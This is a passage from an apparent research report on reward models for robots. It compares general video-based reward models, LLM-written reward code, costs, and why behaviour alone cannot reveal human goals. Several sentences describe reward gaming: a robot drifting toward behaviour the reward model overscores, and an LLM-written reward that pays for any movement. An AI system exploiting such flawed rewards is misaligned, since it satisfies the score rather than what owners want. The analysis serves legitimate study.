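| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | 0.79 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A roughly matches the trained models, though the larger RoboReward model has a slightly lower error of 0.67. With a stronger base model, D&A outperforms all of them. Memmel and colleagues tried 28 base models from four families and found that better models generally gave better rewards, with no new training.

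The describing step may matter less as base models improve. GPT-5.5 also reaches an error of 0.63 when asked directly but allowed a lot of reasoning. On Robometer's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon did as well when asked directly as with D&A, though Memmel and colleagues suspect its training data included that benchmark.

The researchers also used D&A to train a real robot to put fruit in a bowl. At first, the robot kept picking up an ice cream cone instead and succeeded only 10% of the time. D&A gave no reward for picking up the cone, and after about 90 minutes the success rate was 100%. With TOPReward, an older method that also needs no robot training, the success rate ended at 5%. This was one task on one robot, and the researchers didn't compare D&A with a person's judgements or a hand-written reward.

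A smaller general model used without tuning can help on one task and hurt on another. Wu and colleagues used the scores of an untuned 8-billion-parameter model to choose which of a robot's own attempts it should imitate. Success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. Their trained model raised success on all four tasks they tried.

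### Where the cost went

General reward models are still subject to the trade-off between breadth and strength, even though one model covers hundreds of tasks and the owner supplies only a sentence. By the earlier counting argument, short instructions can pick out only a tiny share of all possible reward functions. The model is useful because nearly all the rewards people ask for are in that share, and it learned which ones they are from its training data.

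Much of the cost has therefore moved into data and computing, where many tasks can share it. Robometer's final training run used four processors for about two days, or 192 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $580, which is little compared with the cost of collecting a million recordings or training the underlying vision-language model. However, nearly all of the recordings already existed, and the underlying model has many other uses. D&A costs almost nothing to train, but scoring each video costs between 1.5 and 6 cents. At 3.5 cents per video, scoring about 16,500 videos costs as much as Robometer's training run.

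The work of checking a general reward model is harder to share across tasks. If a manufacturer tests the model on 59 failed attempts at a chore and it classifies none of them as successes, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it would misclassify fewer than 5% of such failures. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, training took 6,000 steps and an attempt lasted at most 70, so a person could judge every attempt at a task with perhaps a hundred yes/no answers. Checking the model this thoroughly on every new chore would use up much of the human judging it saves.

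The manufacturer can do most of the checking once, on a wide sample of chores, and leave the owner to spot-check new ones. The manufacturer should repeat some checks during training, because a robot that learns from a reward model drifts towards behaviour that the model scores too highly, and a set of failures collected before training may not include that behaviour.

### Writing a new reward for each task

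Language models can also reduce the work of specifying a task the traditional way, by writing its reward as code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a simulator's code and a task description. GPT-4 wrote several reward programs, the system trained an agent with each, and GPT-4 used the training statistics to revise the best program. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

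A reward written as code is easy to inspect, and it can be exact about distances and forces, which a video model has to estimate. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs need variables like a mug's position or a drawer's angle. These are available in a simulator but usually not in a real kitchen. Memmel and colleagues show what can happen without them. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to write rewards for unfolding it. The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, which rewards any movement.

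The less time it takes to write a reward for each task, the more tasks a general reward model must cover before it saves time overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reward takes eight hours to write by hand, while a general model took 3,000 hours to build and needs half an hour of checking per task. The general model saves 7.5 hours per task, so it makes up its building time after 400 tasks. If a language model cuts the writing to one hour, the general model saves only half an hour per task and needs 6,000 tasks to make up that time.

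The same progress also makes general reward models easier to build. If a method like D&A takes 100 hours to set up on top of an existing model, it recovers that time after 200 tasks, even if it saves only half an hour on each. D&A is also partly a task-by-task approach, since it writes a new success criterion for every task, though in words instead of code.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

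If the owner didn't give the robot even the sentence, it would have to work out what she wants by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone can't settle this. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. The paper calls the second part a *planner*, which can be any rule, even a very bad one, that takes a reward function and returns behaviour.

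Suppose the owner wants her porcelain cup either put in the dishwasher or washed by hand. With two possible wants and two possible actions, there are four planners. The table shows what she does in each case.

| Planner | If she wants the dishwasher | If she wants hand-washing |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she wants | dishwasher | by hand |
| Does the opposite | by hand | dishwasher |
| Always uses the dishwasher | dishwasher | dishwasher |
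| Always washes by hand | by hand | by hand |

The robot sees her wash the cup by hand. Four of the eight combinations fit, two in each column, so if all eight were equally likely beforehand, the robot has learned nothing about what she wants. This is the porcelain cup example from the start of the report, with goals in place of labels. The general result holds for the same reason. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, even if it is only the one that ignores the reward. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the argument works even if the robot knows what she would do in every situation.

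The natural reply is that some of these explanations are silly and a preference for simplicity should remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Let π be the owner's complete behaviour, and suppose the sensible explanation is a planner p with a reward function R. A program that contains p and R can compute π by running one on the other, so describing π takes at most a few more bits than describing p and R. Three other explanations can then be built from π:

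- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what π does.
- She always does the worst thing possible by her own lights, and her goal is to avoid doing what π does.
- She wants nothing, and π is pure habit.

Each of these adds only a short, fixed piece of program to π, so all three are at worst slightly more complex than the sensible explanation. They are probably simpler, because the sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and π doesn't contain that information. Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward changes the program's length by only a few bits.

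The phrase "a few bits" leaves some room for objection, because a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of a million. In a suitable programming language, the sensible explanation might therefore be much more probable than the others. But a designer who chooses the language for that reason builds in an assumption about people, just as choosing a reference machine builds in an assumption about the world.

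Robots can learn what people want despite the theorem, but they need an assumption about how people make mistakes, and the choice of assumption matters. Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether the owner wants the cup washed by hand, and believes she has a 90% chance of doing what she wants on any given evening. If her mistakes are independent from one evening to the next, seeing her wash the cup by hand three times makes it 99.9% likely that she wants this. If instead 10% of owners get it wrong every evening, perhaps because they misread the label on the cup, the probability is 90% after the first evening and stays there.

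### What reward models assume about people

General reward models make such assumptions. Wu and colleagues treat later frames of a demonstration as closer to the goal, which assumes that demonstrators know what they are doing and work steadily towards the goal. If a demonstrator wipes an already clean plate before putting it away, the wiping counts as progress.

Liang and colleagues had to correct this assumption by hand. Operators often finish a task and then move the arm back to its starting position before they stop recording. Taken literally, their behaviour implies that moving the arm back is part of the goal. For each source, the researchers watched ten recordings, decided when the task was finished, and set one cut-off for the whole source. This took about two minutes per source. They couldn't have worked out the goal from the recordings alone, because an operator who wanted the arm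 moved back would have produced the same ones.

Explicit ratings carry more information about what a person wants than her behaviour does. If she gives an attempt 5 out of 5 under a written rubric, we can safely assume she didn't mean the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't imply that reward models trained on ratings will fail, and the experiments show that they often work. But training on ratings relies on raters noticing everything they care about. If a rater gives full marks to a video in which the robot cracks a cup, she may not mind the crack or may not have seen it, and the rating doesn't show which.

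Partial credit also involves assumptions. In one of Memmel and colleagues' examples, a robot had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8, which D&A scored as 92% complete. This way of scoring is reasonable for coffee but would be a poor way to grade a robot that measures medicine.

The benchmarks in this field mostly test whether a model can judge if the robot followed the instruction, not whether it can account for what the owner left unsaid. Lee and colleagues, for instance, grade only the final state, so a robot that slams a glass onto the right shelf gets full marks as long as the glass doesn't break. One of Memmel and colleagues' tasks is to move a bowl of sweets without crashing, but the instruction states that requirement explicitly. An owner could add "without breaking anything" to every request, or the manufacturer could add it automatically, but this would help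 only when the damage is visible, because, as Liang and colleagues note, a model given only video has no direct access to contact forces.
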